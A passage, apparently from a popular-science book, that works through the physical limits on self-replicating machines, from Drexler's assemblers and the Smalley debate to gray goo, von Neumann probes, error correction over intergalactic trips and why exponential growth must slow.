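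Energy supply also limits how fast machines can replicate. Binder's energy calculation leaves out machines that build with atomic precision, but he considers what they would change. They would still need weeks to double if they had to store energy overnight and send it across a country, because even tiny machines need energy to make batteries and power lines. If they used the energy on the spot, the thickness of the solar panels would set the limit, and he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. Algae can be faster because their cells are only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, so a gram of algae can catch much more light than a gram of his solar film.

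### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's objections

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines as small as bacteria that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond. They could make a much wider range of products than bacteria can, and work with materials that living things don't use, such as diamond. Drexler's example contains about a billion atoms and places a million of them a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours there would be 68 billion assemblers, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth if they hadn't already run out of materials.

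Assemblers would need to replicate because a single one would be too slow to be useful. The chemist Richard Smalley calculated in 2001 that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of anything. If the assembler itself consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in one second. If every copy did the same, after 50 seconds there would be enough assemblers to make the 30 grams in about a second.

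Smalley thought assemblers were impossible, and debated Drexler about it in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. He had two main objections to a molecular arm. A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around where the bond forms, and there isn't room for enough "fingers" to control them all. The fingers are also made of atoms, so the atom they are carrying may stick to them.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip single atoms. His machines would bring larger molecules together and let ordinary chemistry form the bond. Cells already do this with ribosomes, which follow coded instructions to join amino acids into proteins. Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry assemblers would use if they worked without water. Drexler said that biological machines could build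 the first simple devices, which would then build others that worked in dry conditions.

Ribosomes assemble molecules according to a program, so the claim that no machine can do this is false. Researchers at IBM also showed in 1989 that a fine metal tip could move single xenon atoms into chosen positions on a cold surface, so atoms don't always stick to the tool. But Smalley's question about chemistry still has no full answer. Chemists have since made a molecule that joins a few amino acids in a set order, but it takes hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds several a second. Nobody has built a device that can make a solid machine part atom by atom, let alone another such device, so Drexler's 17 minutes is an estimate for a hypothetical machine.

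Drexler later abandoned the free-living replicator as a way to manufacture things. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a desktop factory in which specialised devices stay in fixed places and pass parts along conveyor belts. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argue that machines that can feed and copy themselves in the wild would be needlessly complicated and inefficient for manufacturing. Factories could still make more factories, so their number could grow exponentially, but each one would need purified chemicals and electricity from outside. Their growth would therefore depend on how fast the chemical plants and power stations could multiply.

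### Runaway replicators

*Engines of Creation* also describes the best-known fear about such machines, which is that tough replicators able to consume almost anything could escape and reduce the living world to dust within days. Drexler called this "gray goo" and later regretted the phrase. His desktop factories couldn't escape because they would stop working without their supplies. Someone might still build a free-living replicator as a weapon, if one is possible.

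Robert Freitas examined how fast it could spread in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000). He assumed that turning living matter into replicators would release about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram. The world contains roughly 10^15 kilograms of dry living matter, so consuming it all would release 10^23 joules. In one week, that would average

10^23 / 604,800 ≈ 1.7 × 10^17 watts,

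or 170,000 terawatts, more than all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Replicators that moved this fast would heat their surroundings severely and be very easy to detect.

Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 °C would need about 20 months. The rough rule from the previous section gives about 1 °C for the same heat, before feedbacks, so his estimate of the warming may be high, but faster replication would still cause more warming. Freitas concluded that, with careful monitoring, people could detect every case he examined in time to respond.

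The heat depends on chemistry, so a more efficient replicator could spread faster for the same warming. It would still have to travel to new material, because replicators in the middle of a consumed area would have nothing left to use. Growth would continue only at the edge, as in a colony of bacteria. Freitas's calculation rules out a disaster that is both sudden and unnoticed, but it can't show that anyone would be ready to stop a slower one, even if they detected it.

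### Probes that build more probes

In space, replicators would have more room and could shed heat in all directions, but they would have to cross enormous distances. In 1980 Freitas designed a spacecraft that would carry a 443-ton seed factory to another star. The factory would spend 500 years copying itself and building up an industry, which would then launch more spacecraft. Writers often call these von Neumann probes.

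How fast the probes spread depends on how long they stop as well as on how fast they fly. If they travel at speed v between stars a distance d apart, and spend τ years at each one, they advance at an average speed of

d / (d/v + τ).

If stars are 10 light years apart and probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping for 500 years at each star, each step takes 600 years. The probes would need six million years to cross the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide. With one-year stops, they would need about one million. The doubling time of the factories therefore matters less than it does on Earth, and both crossing times are a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age.

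Nearly complete closure is essential, because nobody can resupply a distant probe with the parts it can't make. Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein (2021) proposed a probe, based on existing and near-term technology, that could make 70 per cent of its own mass. It would bring its chips and solar cells from home. If the first probe carried the missing 30 per cent for 1,000 descendants, that cargo alone would weigh as much as 300 probes. Probes of this design could explore nearby stars but couldn't fill a galaxy.

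The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1981 that the absence of such probes in the solar system shows that no other intelligent beings exist in the galaxy. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that sensible beings would never build them, because unchecked replicators would consume most of the galaxy's matter. Freitas thought that more modest probes could be here unnoticed. The absence of probes could also mean that they are much harder to build than Tipler assumed, so we can learn little from it about whether we could build them.

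### Sending probes to other galaxies

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a larger project in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013). They proposed to take Mercury apart, turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and use the power to launch a probe at every reachable galaxy.

The swarm would start with one square kilometre of collectors, which would power the mining of material for more. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the collectors convert a third of the sunlight, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off Mercury, and that half of the material becomes collectors. They also assumed that it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector in orbit. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, and most of the planet would be removed in the last four.

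The five-year wait limits the swarm's growth far more than energy does. By a rough calculation from their figures, a collector takes less than two days to capture enough energy to lift the material for another. Without a wait, the swarm could double every day or so, but with it, Binder's model of delays gives a doubling time of about eight months. The swarm needs about 55 doublings, which at that rate would take about 36 years, close to their result.

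The probes themselves would be tiny. In one version, the replicator weighs 30 grams, and fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns fire it at half the speed of light. Its energy of motion, (γ − 1)mc², is then

0.155 × 0.03 × (3 × 10^8)² ≈ 4 × 10^14 joules,

which is about 20 seconds of the world's present energy use. γ is the factor by which relativity increases the energy of a moving body, 1.155 at this speed.

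Stopping a probe takes much more energy than starting it, because the probe has to carry its own braking fuel. For a rocket with an exhaust speed of 5 per cent of the speed of light, slowing from half the speed of light requires a launch mass 3^10, or about 59,000, times the payload. The 30-gram replicator becomes a rocket of 1.8 tonnes. Launching one to each of the 116 million galaxies within reach at this speed would take about eight seconds of the Sun's total output. The six hours in the title refer to the solar output needed for the launches, a figure that leaves room for heavier probes, spares and losses.

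The plan's weak point is therefore the 30-gram replicator, not energy. The replicator has to land on an unknown body and build a complete industry from it. NASA's proposed seed factory would have weighed three million times as much, and it was designed for the Moon, whose soil people had already analysed. An acorn weighs only a few grams and grows into a tree that makes more acorns, so mass alone doesn't rule the probe out. But an acorn needs soil, water and air, and for something that small to replicate on bare rock would require something close to Drexler's molecular manufacturing.

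### Errors and damage on the way

The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light years away, so a probe at half the speed of light would take five million years to get there. No machine has worked for even a thousandth of that time. Radiation would slowly corrupt the probe's instructions, and dust could destroy it. At this speed, a one-milligram grain hits with the energy of about three tonnes of TNT. Sending several probes to each galaxy would help if they don't all fail for the same reason.

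Information is easier to protect than hardware. Freitas and Merkle's upper estimate for the description of a replicator was 10^12 bits. Suppose that radiation flips one bit in a million each century (an invented figure), and that the probe carries five copies of the description. If it compares them every century and corrects each bit by majority vote, an error gets through only when at least three of the five copies are wrong in the same place. The chance of that is about 10 × (10^−6)³, or 10^−17 per bit. Over 50,000 centuries, the expected number of errors in the whole description is

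10^−17 × 10^12 × 50,000 = 0.5.

If the probe compares the copies only on arrival, about a billion errors remain uncorrected. More copies would make regular repair even safer, but the probe has to power up to do it. The plutonium that powers today's distant spacecraft loses half its heat every 88 years, and there is hardly any starlight between galaxies. The probe would need a power source and repair equipment that still worked after millions of years.

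Copying errors can also build up when probes make more probes. Probes spreading from star to star would go through about 10,000 generations to cross the Milky Way. If one copy in 10,000 had a defect that its descendants inherited, only 37 per cent of lines of descent would arrive without one. Probes could check their copies and scrap the bad ones. Alternatively, a large base could launch probes directly at every target, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, which would keep the number of generations small.

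Most defects would stop a probe from working, but the dangerous ones would change its behaviour and leave it able to replicate. For example, designers might tell probes to stop replicating once each star had a few, and a copy that lost this instruction would keep multiplying after the others had stopped. If each copy had a one in a trillion chance of losing the instruction, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of 100 billion copies did. Probes would therefore have to check one another for defects as well as themselves.

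### Why exponential growth has to end

Even perfect replicators can't keep doubling at a constant rate, because they run out of nearby material. Suppose that they spread outwards in all directions at a constant speed v. After t years they have reached a volume of

(4/3)π(vt)³.

This volume grows with the cube of time, so it doubles when t rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. After 100 years, the next doubling takes 26 years. After 1,000 years it takes 260, and after a million years it takes 260,000. Faster probes reach more space, but each doubling still takes 26 per cent of the time already passed.

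An industry that doubled its power use every year would meet this limit soon. If it started at the 20 terawatts that people use now, it would need the Sun's entire output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts after 44 years, a second Sun a year later, and about 70 million billion Suns after 100 years. Even probes that left at the speed of light in the first year would by then have reached only about 15,000 stars, most of them much dimmer than the Sun. The volume within reach would be growing by about 3 per cent a year at that point, and by 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years.

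More efficient machines could get more out of each star, but physics limits how much, so they would add only a finite number of doublings. The shape of the galaxy slows growth further. The Milky Way is a disc a few thousand light years thick, and once the probes have reached its top and bottom, the number of stars within reach grows only with the square of time. Each doubling then takes 41 per cent as long as the expansion has already lasted. Beyond the disc there are few stars until the next large galaxy.

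Over much longer distances, galaxies are spread fairly evenly, so growth can again follow the cube of time for a while. But the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an increasing rate, and a probe that leaves now can never reach most of them. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many galaxies such a probe could reach.

| Speed of the probe | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 116 million |
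| 80% | 762 million |
| 99% | 4.13 billion |

The number of reachable galaxies falls slowly as the launch is delayed. The expansion of the universe takes billions of years to make a large difference, so a civilisation that spent another thousand years developing more reliable probes would lose only a tiny fraction of them.
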